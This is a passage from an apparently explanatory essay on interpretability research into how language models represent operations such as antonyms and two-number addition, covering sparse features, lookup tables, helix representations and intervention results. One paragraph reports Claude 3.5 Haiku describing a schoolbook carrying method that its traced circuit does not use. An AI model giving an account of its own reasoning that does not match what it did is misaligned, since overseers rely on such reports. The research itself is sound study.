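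They found hundreds of neurons that strongly distinguish the language of the prompt, and tens that distinguish the word or the scale it belongs to, such as a layer 16 neuron for "hot" and a layer 14 neuron for temperature. But they found no neuron that encodes the antonym relation in every prompt. On questions about state capitals, an important "state capital" neuron was active every time.

This only partly conflicts with the Claude study, which found a collection of antonym features rather than a single one. The search design also made an antonym neuron hard to find. The prompts vary in language, word and scale, but the task is always to give an antonym, so there are no synonym prompts to compare against. The scoring method also holds attention patterns fixed. If antonym neurons in Llama work by redirecting attention, as the features in Claude seem to, they would score low and could drop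 out of the circuit.

The capitals neuron is not a clear case of an operation either, because a neuron that is active on every question about state capitals might represent the topic while other parts of the model map each state to its capital.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports antonym circuits that are consistent across five languages. The paper asks models trained on different proportions of English text for the opposite of "men". When a model fails, a cluster of features for "men and women" is missing. The paper suggests that this cluster leads to the right answer, while a separate circuit only copies "men" from the prompt.

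A cluster for a pair of words may perform part of an antonym operation, though it is not one itself. A model that represents "hot" and "temperature" has most of what it needs to produce "cold", but it also needs a mechanism that selects the opposite end of the scale. In the open models, the evidence for pairs and scales is clearer than the evidence for this mechanism.

### Breaking a task vector into features

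Another approach is to start with a vector known to induce a task and look for dictionary features in it. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, mainly with Gemma 1 2B, an open model with 18 layers. They averaged the residual stream at the arrows in prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small", then added the average to the residual stream of a prompt without examples.

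Simply passing this vector through a sparse autoencoder worked badly. The vector activated more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and its reconstruction had less effect on the task than the original. The team suggests that this is partly because an autoencoder learns from individual states, and an average of many states looks unlike any of them.

They therefore developed a cleaning procedure:

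1. Use the autoencoder's output as a first guess at the strength θ of each feature.
2. Rebuild a vector from these strengths and add it at the arrow of prompts without examples.
3. Measure how badly the model predicts the right answers.
4. Adjust the strengths to reduce both this error and the total strength of the features, then repeat.

The quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = prediction error(θ) + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + |θ₃| + …)

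The second term pushes the strengths of unhelpful features to zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes. Across several models, cleaning removed 50–80% of the active features while preserving the vector's effect on the task.

The autoencoder learned its features without antonym labels, but the cleaning procedure then uses 24 pairs of queries and correct answers to choose among them. This search could select features that happen to help when added together, even if the model doesn't use them for the task. The best evidence against this is that the selected antonym feature is also active in ordinary web text, on phrases such as "between northern and southern" and "light and darkness", usually just before the second of the two opposites.

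### Detecting a task and executing it

Kharlapenko and colleagues call such features task-execution features, or executors. They traced what activates these features and found a second kind, task-detection features, which respond when a task has just been completed. For example, the antonym detector fires on "Long" in a text that lists a "Short Term Target" and then a "Long Term Target". The two kinds are active in different places in a prompt with examples.

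| | Detectors | Executors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activity on the answers in the examples | 96.8% | 6.5% |
| Share of activity on the arrows | 0.0% | 89.8% |
| Layer used for steering | 11 | 12 |
| In ordinary text, active | On the word that completes a pair | Just before that word |

A detector is a property feature by the definition used here, since it activates when an antonym has just appeared. An executor is closer to an operation feature. The distinction also fits Todd and colleagues' finding that function-vector heads attend most to the answers in the examples. Those heads could well carry information from detectors to the position where executors act.

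To test the link, the team removed the strongest detector for each task while holding attention patterns fixed. The matching executors became much less active, though the effect was weaker for two tasks: naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. Removing the detector for one translation task also affected the executors for other translation tasks, so these tasks seem to share part of the circuit. They also share a general translation executor, so other features have to specify the language. Claude's antonym circuit similarly represents the operation separately from the language.

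Adding a single executor to prompts without examples usually helped with one task or a few closely related ones. The main chart exaggerates this pattern somewhat, because it rescales the scores for each task and sets low ones to zero. The unprocessed version still shows only a few features with a strong effect on each task. As in the Claude experiments, the features needed amplifying. In Gemma 1 2B one strength worked for every feature, but in Gemma 2 2B the team had to search for the best strength for each, between 30 and 300.

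Subtracting executors when the prompt contained examples had much less specific effects. Many features hurt performance on several tasks when subtracted, including features with no particular connection to any of those tasks. So an executor can be enough to push a model towards a task, but these tests don't show that the model relies on that feature when it has examples.

The size of the full circuits also counts against a single feature per operation. The team measured how much of the model's performance a circuit C preserves when they remove everything else in the layers they studied:

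faithfulness(C) = (performance with only C − performance with nothing) / (performance of the full model − performance with nothing)

Reaching an average faithfulness of 0.6 took about 500 nodes from layers 10 to 17 alone, where a node is one feature on one type of token, such as arrows. When the team restricted the removal to layers 11 and 12, 10 to 60 nodes were enough. The circuits are at least specific, because removing a task's most important nodes until its faithfulness fell to 0.3 mostly left unrelated tasks intact. The team often saw several competing executors and detectors for the same task.

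### Does a feature's effect change with the operand?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) directly measured how one feature's effect on the scores in Gemma-2-2B varies with the operand, which neither the antonym edits nor the steering experiments measure. The paper calls a feature "pointer-like" if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, and "value-like" if it is tied to fixed information such as a city's country.

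The search for pointer-like features used four tasks: copying a word that followed an earlier pattern, giving the label attached to certain words, applying rules about made-up categories, and translating. Features qualified if they were active at the last token on at least 90% of a task's examples and met a similar requirement across different sets of examples. This left between 4 and 78 features per task, depending on the type of autoencoder.

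Removing each set lowered accuracy by between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points, always more than removing the same number of other features with similar frequency and strength. In one case, removing nine features cut accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the comparison sets left it at 93.6% on average. The model evidently relies on these groups, but the test doesn't show what any single feature in them does.

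The team then removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and compared how the scores changed.

Of the 239 pointer-like features, only 3 changed the scores in a consistent direction. Another 3 had effects confined to a few directions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of the patterns the team tested for. One would expect consistent effects to be rare among copying features, because a copying feature should support "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

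But consistent directions are also rare among value-like features: 25 of the 10,632 with enough data showed one, a smaller share than among pointer-like features. The two kinds differ more in how often their effects occupy a few directions, as they did for 14–36% of value-like features, depending on the autoencoder. This comparison is uneven, because the team selected value-like features by whether they could change a fact and pointer-like features by how regularly they were active. A feature that responds to any prompt with examples could pass the regularity test without representing a particular operation, and some of the selected features recurred across several tasks.

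A diffuse effect also fails the third test for an operation feature, which requires the change to depend on the operand in the right way. If a feature encodes copying, removing it should lower the score of "apple" most when the word to copy is "apple", and the score of "car" most when the word is "car". The published analysis compares the overall directions of the changes but does not check whether they track the right answer.

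## Which features does a model use to add two numbers?

There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can run every one and see which operands make a feature fire. A word task such as antonyms has too many possible operands to test this way. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums on Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced one of them, 36 + 59, through the model in detail.

The full prompt is "calc: 36+59=". Haiku doesn't need the word "calc:", but it helps the smaller 18-layer model the team also studied.

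### Operand plots

An operand plot is a 100-by-100 grid with one cell for each sum. The colour of a cell shows how active the feature is on the "=" token of that sum. A feature that responds to one operand produces stripes. Sums with the same result lie on a diagonal, so a feature that responds to the result produces diagonal lines.

| Type of feature | When it fires | Shape on the plot | Examples from 36 + 59 |
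|---|---|---|---|
| Add | One operand meets a condition | Horizontal or vertical stripes | "add _9", "add ~57" |
| Lookup table | Each operand meets a condition of its own | Separate points or patches, often repeated as a grid | "_6 + _9", "~36 + ~60" |
| Sum | The result meets a condition | Diagonal lines | "sum = _5", "sum ~92", "sum = _95" |

The underscore stands for any digits and "~" means "approximately", so "add _9" means adding a number that ends in 9.

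Some conditions specify an exact number, while others allow ranges 2 to 50 numbers wide. Many depend only on the last digit or the last two digits, and a few repeat every 2, 5, 25 or 50 numbers. A few features respond to how a number is written, such as whether it starts with 51, but these have little influence on the answer. The team also found features that are active on most sums regardless of which numbers are added, and a miscellaneous group that looks like a mixture of the main types. They sorted all of these features by hand.

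Two more plots show which numbers a feature promotes directly and, for early features, which number tokens activate it. The researchers therefore know exactly when each feature fires on these 10,000 prompts and have a good idea of what it does, which is a more complete description than most other features in this field have.

### Following 36 + 59 through the model

Simplified, the model's route to 95 has five steps.

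1. On the tokens "36" and "59", early features respond to the whole number, its last digit and its rough size. They include "ends in 6", "ends in 9", "about 30" and "about 59".
2. Attention heads copy this information to the "=" token, where most of the computation happens. Add features such as "add _9" and "add ~57" become active there.
3. Lookup table features combine the two operands, either by last digit ("_6 + _9") or by rough size ("~36 + ~60").
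4. The lookup table features activate sum features. "_6 + _9" leads to "sum = _5", and "~36 + ~60" leads to "sum ~92".
5. Both paths feed "sum = _95", which fires when the last two digits of the result are 95, and the model outputs 95.

Neither path is enough alone. The last-digit path narrows the answer to 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195. These candidates are ten apart, so the size path only has to be accurate to within 5 to pick out the right one. For example, an estimate of 92 picks out 95 because it is closer to 95 than to 85.

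This method also needs no carrying. Someone adding column by column has to carry the ten from 6 + 9 = 15 into the tens column. The size path estimates the sum from the full numbers instead of their tens digits, so the estimate already includes that ten.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 and then for a brief explanation, it nevertheless said it had used the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the "95" in that conversation and found the same types of features as in the shorter prompt. They suggest that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to add through a separate process.

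### Is "add 9" an operation?

A lookup table feature works much like the hidden units in the four-unit network described earlier, each of which fired only when its operand and its task were both present. The "add _9" feature increases the activation of many lookup table features that involve a 9, including "_0 + _9", "_6 + _9" and "_9 + _9". The other operand determines which of them crosses its threshold. The effect of "add _9" on the answer therefore depends on the other operand, as the third test for an operation feature requires.

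But "ends in 6" also passes the test, because its effect depends on whether the other number ends in 9. Addition is symmetrical, so calling one number the operand and the other part of the operation is arbitrary. Ameisen and colleagues give an "add 9" feature as an example of a feature that performs a function, but one could also call it a property feature for sums with an operand that ends in 9.

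Operand plots cover only additions, so they cannot show whether the feature represents the operand itself or is specific to addition. If the feature also fires on "36 − 59 =", it represents the operand, but if it fires only when the model has to add, its name should include "add".

The simplified graph also has no feature that specifies addition rather than subtraction or multiplication. The team says that it often leaves out necessary but "boring" features, such as those for "this is a math problem". Those features might be the most relevant to how models represent operations.

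### The parallelogram constraint

Why doesn't the model go straight from the operands to the sum features? Ameisen and colleagues have a neat argument that it can't.

Suppose a feature reads the two operands directly. Each operand makes its own contribution to the feature's input, so for the sum x + y the total input is

f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c

where u(x) comes from the first operand, v(y) from the second, and c is a constant. For any two sums x + y and z + w, it follows that

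f(x, y) + f(z, w) = f(x, w) + f(z, y)

since both sides contain the same four contributions and the same constants. Now suppose that the feature fires when its input exceeds some threshold t, and that it fires on both x + y and z + w. The left side is then greater than 2t, so at least one term on the right must be greater than t. The feature must therefore also fire on x + w or on z + y. The team calls this the parallelogram constraint.

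A feature for "the sum is 5" should fire on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. But if it reads the operands directly, adding a contribution from each and firing when the total exceeds a threshold, it must also fire on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, whatever the contributions and threshold are. Those sums are 4 and 6.

A one-step feature that fires whenever the sum ends in 5 would also fire on at least 45 of the 90 pairs of last digits whose sum does not. Ten pairs give a sum that ends in 5, from 0 + 5 to 9 + 6. Firing on any two of them forces the feature to fire on at least one wrong pair as well. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten, and each forces a different wrong pair.

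A lookup table feature avoids the problem by responding to far fewer inputs. For example, a feature could receive 1 from a 6 at the end of the first operand, 1 from a 9 at the end of the second, and nothing from anything else. With a threshold of 1.5, it fires only when the first operand ends in 6 and the second ends in 9. A sum feature can then combine the lookup table features for all the pairs of last digits whose sum ends in 5.

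The "_6 + _9" feature in Haiku also fires when the order is reversed. By the constraint, a feature that read the operands directly and fired on both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 would also have to fire on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. So even this feature seems to need an earlier step. The add features may provide one, because some respond when either operand meets the condition. This would work as long as they respond about equally to one 9 and two 9s.

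The constraint shows that the model needs some intermediate step, but the step doesn't have to be a lookup table. Take three units that each compare the sum s with a threshold, and combine their outputs:

ReLU(s − 4) − 2 ReLU(s − 5) + ReLU(s − 6)

This equals 1 when s is 5 and 0 for every other whole number. None of the three units responds to a particular pair of operands, so the evidence that Haiku uses lookup tables has to come from the features themselves.

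### Suppressing parts of the circuit

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time while Haiku computed 36 + 59. They did not merely set the features to zero but pushed them to a negative multiple of their normal activity. (The text gives this as −1 times the original value, while the caption of the chart gives −2.)

| Features suppressed | Effect on the two paths | Effect on the answer |
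|---|---|---|
| "ends in 6" | Last-digit path weakens, size path mostly unaffected | 98 |
| "ends in 9" | Last-digit path weakens, size path mostly unaffected | 91 |
| "about 30" or "about 59" | Size path weakens, last-digit path unaffected | Not reported as a single number |
| "_6 + _9" | Loses the link from last digits to "sum = _5" | Spreads over a range of about 5 |
| "sum = _95" | Loses the feature that combines the paths | Spreads over a wider band |

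The best evidence for two separate paths is that the team could weaken either one and leave the other largely unaffected. The spread of about 5 also fits well. Without the lookup table feature, the rest of the circuit still narrows the answer to a few neighbouring numbers. Any five consecutive numbers include at most one that ends in 5, so the last digit is enough to choose among them.

The team warns against taking the digits in these answers too seriously. The model would get 98 if it kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 = 18. But by the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, and it gives 91.

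I think the graph implies only that the last digit should go wrong in both cases while the rough size should stay right, and both 98 and 91 fit that. It doesn't imply a particular wrong digit, because suppressing "ends in 6" removes the last digit of one operand without supplying another, and the model never produces negative feature activity on its own.

Replacing one lookup table feature with another would be a stricter test, because the swap should produce a specific new digit. Lindsey and colleagues report a successful swap, though in a text where the addition is only implicit. The suppression experiments also cover only one sum, and results from a few hundred sums would be stronger evidence.

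Attribution graphs cannot explain attention, but this matters less for addition than it did for antonyms. To add two numbers, attention heads mainly have to copy the operands to the "=" token, which they can do the same way whatever the numbers are. The operands then interact inside the MLPs, where the graphs can trace the interaction.

### Connections across all 10,000 sums

An attribution graph describes one prompt. To see whether the circuit for 36 + 59 is part of a larger system, the team calculated how strongly each addition feature would push every other one on any prompt. They call this the virtual weight from a source feature s to a target feature t:

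weight from s to t = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …) · e

Here the d's are the directions that s writes to each layer before t reads the residual stream, and e is t's encoder direction. A large positive weight means that t responds to what s writes.

These weights are hard to interpret across a whole dictionary. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them that has no effect on what the model does. The team avoided most of this interference by keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. They published a map of the connections among 2,931 such features in the 18-layer model.

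The weights in Haiku that connect the features active on 36 + 59 to other features form a sensible pattern. The "_6 + _9" feature feeds "sum = _95" and also features for sums ending in 15, 25, 35 and so on, which presumably fire when the size path supports them. "Sum = _5" receives input from other lookup table features whose digits add to 5 or 15, such as "_4 + _1" and "_8 + _7". The "~36 + ~60" feature receives input from "add ~62" as well as from "add ~57".

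The lookup table features also affect the output directly. "_6 + _9" raises the scores of numbers ending in 5, and the low-precision features raise the scores of numbers in their range. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers. Before then, the model has partial answers that together specify one number.

The team reports that most of the connections make sense given the operand plots, but it judged this by eye. The weights also omit any influence that passes through attention heads. And 2,931 features is a lot for a task that a person can do with 55 memorised single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. Some of the excess comes from the many levels of precision, but some may come from the dictionary splitting one feature into several.

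### The same heuristics in single neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already used operand plots on ordinary MLP neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, and found a similar set of partial answers, which they call a bag of heuristics. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. Their prompts are bare calculations such as "226 – 68 =" and cover all four basic operations. Most of the figures below are for Llama 3 8B, which represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token.

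They first looked for the parts of the model that matter. While the model worked on "226 – 68 =", they replaced the output of one MLP layer or attention head with its output on another sum, such as "21 + 17 =". They then measured

effect = ½ [ (P′(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P′(r)) / P′(r) ]

where r is the right answer (158), r′ is the answer to the other sum (38), and P and P′ are the probabilities before and after the replacement. The effect is large if the replacement makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely.

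Only a few attention heads matter, and each copies information from one operand or from the operator to the last token. The MLPs of the middle and late layers then build the answer. A linear classifier cannot read the answer from the last token with high accuracy before layer 16 of 32. When the team kept only the important components and replaced the rest with their averages, the model retained 96% of its performance, averaged over the four operations. In Haiku, too, attention heads copy the operands and MLPs combine them.

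Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) are enough for the model to calculate correctly. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation, and the rest are also important for at least one other. This suggests that some units are specific to addition while others respond to the numbers in any calculation, which bears on whether "add 9" is a good name.

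For each important neuron, the team compared the arithmetic problems that activate it with the numbers whose scores it raises. For example, one neuron in layer 24 activates on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Neurons that depend on both operands tend to promote plausible results in this way. Neurons that depend on a single operand often write information for later layers instead, so they resemble Haiku's add features.

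The team classified neurons automatically by comparing the sums that most activate each neuron with the sums that fit each heuristic, such as "the first operand is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". They counted a neuron as implementing a heuristic if the overlap exceeded 0.6. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implement at least one heuristic.

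That percentage is hard to judge on its own, because a longer list of heuristics gives every neuron more chances to match one. The researchers also wrote the list after looking at the neurons' plots, and they acknowledge that their categories reflect patterns that people find easy to recognise.

### Does removing a heuristic hurt the right sums?

If the labels are right, disabling the neurons for one heuristic should mainly affect sums to which that heuristic applies. Nikankin and colleagues tested each heuristic on 100 sums that fit it and 100 that did not, all of which the model originally answered correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95% on the sums that fit, and by less on the others.

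After a fall of 29 points, the model still usually gets the answer right. The team says this is because other heuristics support the same answer and many neurons miss some of the sums their heuristic should cover. Both explanations fit the theory, but together they make it hard to refute, because almost any moderate fall would be compatible with it.

In a second experiment, the team disabled, for each sum, the neurons that best matched any of the heuristics that apply to it. In models of different sizes, this reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from heuristics that do not apply. Some of this difference is expected, because the classification already takes into account how much a neuron raises the score of the right answer. The experiment still shows that the operands and the result are enough to predict which neurons a sum depends on.

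The theory explains the model's mistakes less well. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons, although they should have had fewer if the model failed because it lacked suitable heuristics. The team did find that the matching neurons raised the right answer's score slightly more on sums the model got right.

They also followed the Pythia model through training, from step 23,000, when it first does arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons forms gradually. At each earlier stage, the neurons that belong to the final set account for an average of 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contribute. Disabling 25 matching neurons per layer reduces accuracy almost to zero at every stage, so the heuristics do not appear to replace an earlier method.

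Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation. The first claim depends on what counts as an algorithm. An exact last digit and an estimate accurate to within 5 always give the right answer together, so the method that Haiku seems to use would be a good algorithm if each path were reliable. In practice it is a heuristic because the units are unreliable.

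Their results and those of Ameisen's team support each other, since one group studied neurons and the other studied transcoder features in a different model. Both found units for single operands, for results and for combinations of operands, with similar levels of precision. The reason for the combinations may differ, however. The parallelogram constraint applies to units that put a threshold on a sum of their inputs. Llama's MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies one such unit by a second sum of the inputs. For a sum s, the product

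(s − 4.5)(5.5 − s)

is positive only when s is 5, so a gated neuron could in principle detect "the sum is 5" in one step. (It would be negative for larger sums, which would make it an awkward detector.) If Llama has lookup table neurons, the constraint alone does not explain why.

### Later evidence from open models

Arora and colleagues looked for the same types of addition features as Haiku's among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, again using all 10,000 sums. They ranked neurons by how well each one's contribution to the answer distinguishes, say, sums that end in 3 from the rest. They found the same types, including a neuron in layer 21 for the last digit of the result and one in layer 28 for its tens digit. They credit Nikankin's team with finding such neurons first, and add to that work by showing that the neurons meaningfully affect the output as parts of a traced circuit.

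As another check, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) classifies neurons in three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic written in symbols, text and code. The neurons mostly keep the same heuristic in all three forms, though agreement is lower when the comparison requires exactly the same kind of heuristic. Agreement is also lower for division, which has fewer whole-number answers.

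This resembles Nadaf's finding that vectors survive a change of wording. There too, the right answer stayed the same however the problem was written.

Addition may involve fewer neurons than the 200 per layer in Nikankin's circuit. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes earlier work that traces addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, whose activity repeats with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting these neurons to zero cuts accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. The two neuron counts can both be right, because Nikankin's team measured how many neurons are enough for addition when averages replace all the others, while this test shows how few have to be removed before addition fails.

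The paper then examines a transcoder's features in the same layer. Removing the transcoder's 87 addition features lowers accuracy to 30.6%, about as much as removing the 28 neurons. Most of the relevant features are close copies of individual neurons. Removing only the closest copies lowers accuracy to 75.2%, or to 43.7% at twice the strength. A group of features that match neurons less closely also fires on sums, but suppressing only these features has no noticeable effect at realistic strengths. The paper interprets them as artefacts of incomplete training.

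Operand plots can therefore be misleading, because a feature can fire on sums without helping to compute them. But this explanation may be incomplete. Removing all 87 features does far more damage than removing the closest copies, so some of the others apparently matter, at least in combination.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a layer-by-layer study of multi-digit addition in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, lists evidence that models use more orderly procedures than a bag of heuristics, including a proposal that they represent numbers on a helix. It also lists Levy and Geva (2025), who find separate groups of neurons for each decimal position and use them to explain why models often get a single digit wrong. Such errors would also be likely in Haiku's circuit, where a fault in the last-digit path changes the last digit and a fault in the size path would typically shift the answer by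 ten.

*Addition in Four Movements* also cites Kruthoff (2024), who reports that 7-billion-parameter variants of Llama add column by column and then propagate the carry. The early Llama models of that size split numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 uses one token for up to three digits. Nikankin and colleagues had warned that their conclusions might not hold for models with single-digit tokens, since schoolbook addition depends on separating the digits. Whether a model carries the 1 may depend more on how its tokenizer splits numbers than on what the model has learned about arithmetic.

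## Are arithmetic features real parts of the computation, or one way of dividing it up?

Training pushes a sparse dictionary to split a computation into separate features, so finding add, lookup-table and sum features in Haiku doesn't show that the model itself computes with separate parts. Those features might be pieces of a smoother operation, which other researchers describe in terms of circles and rotations.

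### Lookup features outside sums

If "_6 + _9" is a real part of Haiku, it should be active wherever adding a 6 and a 9 helps to predict the next token, whether or not the text looks like a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found several such places in ordinary text that activates the feature. In a table of astronomical measurements, each interval lasts 38 or 39 minutes and one starts at minute 6, so it should end at minute 45. In a table of business costs, $26,880 rises by roughly $9,000 to $35,820, where 26 plus 9 presumably gives the 35. The feature is also active on academic citations, such as one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36).

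The two tables are weak evidence, because anyone who knows the label can probably find a 6 and a 9 in a page of digits. The citation is more convincing because it doesn't give the journal's age, yet the attribution graph combines five features from ordinary sums with features for journals that began around 1960 and for journals that began in a year ending in 0. Suppressing the lookup feature had little direct effect on the output, but it changed the prediction through the sum and output features that depend on it. Replacing the lookup feature with "_9 + _9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as it should, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

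This is the stricter test missing from the experiments on 36 + 59, but it does not show how the model detects that a citation requires addition.

### A sum that the model doesn't say

Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly answers 27. In the attribution graph, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9". They also feed later features that use the 9 as an intermediate step. Features for the type of expression favour this second route.

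A "4 + 5" feature supplies a result that later features can use in different ways, so it can't simply mean "say 9". The evidence for this is a single graph, which Lindsey and colleagues call suggestive, but other models seem to hold intermediate results too. Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues isolate representations of partial sums in four open models solving problems with three operands (*Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*).

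All this supports the idea that models have a general adding mechanism and reuse it. It doesn't show that the mechanism is a lookup table, because any other way of adding could be just as reusable.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a different mechanism for GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They began with how a model represents a single number. In GPT-J's states for the numbers from 0 upwards, they found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, along with a component that grows roughly in a straight line up to 99. They therefore model the state h for a number a as

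h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

where the periods T₁ to T₄ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. B(a) has nine entries, and the matrix C places them in the residual stream. A line combined with one circle traces out a helix, like a spring. Here four circles share one line.

Each circle works like a dial that the number turns to a certain angle. The dial with period 10 shows the last digit, the dial with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even, and the dial with period 100 shows its rough size. To add two numbers, the model only has to add their angles on each dial. For 36 + 59:

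| Period of dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Angle for 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | 0° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | 180° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 342° |

No dial needs a carry from another. The dials with periods 10 and 100 also have much the same functions as Haiku's last-digit path and size path, respectively.

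Kantamneni and Tegmark's choice of periods for the helix was partly a judgement. They included period 100 in part because people write numbers in base 10, and the pattern with period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360. The interventions are therefore better evidence for the helix than the patterns that suggested it.

### The Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark call the procedure the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers. In GPT-J it has four steps:

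1. The model represents a and b as helices on their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the answer.

To test the first step, they ran GPT-J on a sum such as a′ + b and replaced its state for a′ with a state for a. They measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer to a + b. The replacement was either the real state or a reconstruction from the helix formula, the nine directions along which the states vary most, or a polynomial with the same number of terms. The table shows the rise at the best layer for addition and five other tasks.

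| Task | Real state | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect of the real state. On three of the other tasks it does worse than the nine main directions, so the states must contain something else that those tasks use. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no causal effect, which suggests the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit anything.

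The weakest link is the third step. To add two angles x and y, the model needs something equivalent to

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

which multiplies a part of one number by a part of the other. Simply adding the two vectors isn't enough. On the dial with period 10, it would combine 216° and 324° into a point at 270°, halfway between them, when the answer is at 180°. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use an identity like this one, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. They also point to small transformers that use a rival "Pizza" algorithm, which starts from the halfway angle and doubles it. A helix on the way in and another on the way out are compatible with either method. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for a + b has a weaker causal effect than in the other two models, and they think that Llama may use additional algorithms.

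### How a rotation can look like a lookup table

The two accounts sound opposed, but a lookup table feature could be a slice of a rotation. Suppose that a unit reads the period-10 dials of both operands and receives the input

cos(2π(a − 6)/10) + cos(2π(b − 9)/10)

This is a smooth wave in each operand. It reaches 2 when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, and is at most about 1.81 for any other pair of last digits. With a threshold of 1.9, the unit fires only on "_6 + _9", and its operand plot looks exactly like that of a lookup table feature. With a threshold of 1, it fires on 21 of the 100 pairs, in a blurred patch around 6 and 9.

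If there are a hundred such units, one for each pair of last digits, and each writes the angle of its pair's sum to a new dial, the result is one input dial rotated by the angle on the other. A researcher would find a lookup table by plotting the units one at a time, or a rotation by fitting circles to the states before and after them.

GPT-J's neurons partly fit this picture. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the inputs to its 4,587 most influential neurons with waves in a, b and a + b, and the fitted inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of GPT-J neurons after the nonlinear function, which turns a smooth wave into something closer to separate patches. So at least some of the heuristics they found may be the same waves at a later stage. They argued, before the helix study, that periodic features are only one part of a more complex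 mechanism.

A sparse dictionary would probably split a circular representation of digits into separate features even if the model used the circle as a whole. Two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, are enough to describe the circle, but both are active for most digits. The dictionary can instead give each of the ten digits its own feature, so that only one is active at a time. This needs more features but reduces total activity, which training typically penalises.

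A dictionary's bias toward sparse parts can't fully explain lookup table features, because Nikankin's team found similar units among ordinary neurons, without using a dictionary. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports similar pieces in attention. It splits the attention layers of Llama 3.1 8B into sparse units and finds that they fetch operands using several unrelated heuristics. But this method is also designed to find sparse parts, so it has the same bias.

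### Months as numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found something close to both descriptions in the same neurons. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama seems to treat August as 8, calculate 8 + 6 = 14, and convert 14 into February, rather than start at August and move six places round the circle on which language models represent the months.

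The team first searched for a small set of directions that carry the result at the last token, training them so that copying only this part of the state between prompts would change the answer as expected. They then copied results between questions about months and ordinary sums. Copying the result from "six months after August" into a sum made the model complete it with 14, and copying the result from 6 + 8 into a question about months made it answer February. Two questions about months can have the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, and copying their results led to different numbers.

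When Llama answered questions such as "twenty months after October" incorrectly, the copied state still produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of interventions. The model had apparently added correctly but then failed to convert 30 to June.

Copying from months into sums also raised the probability of the right number plus 100, so 14 came with an "echo" at 114. Dials whose periods all divide 100 would produce this echo, because 14 and 114 have the same angle on each of them. But a lookup table could produce it too, since Haiku's "sum = _95" feature also doesn't depend on the hundreds digit.

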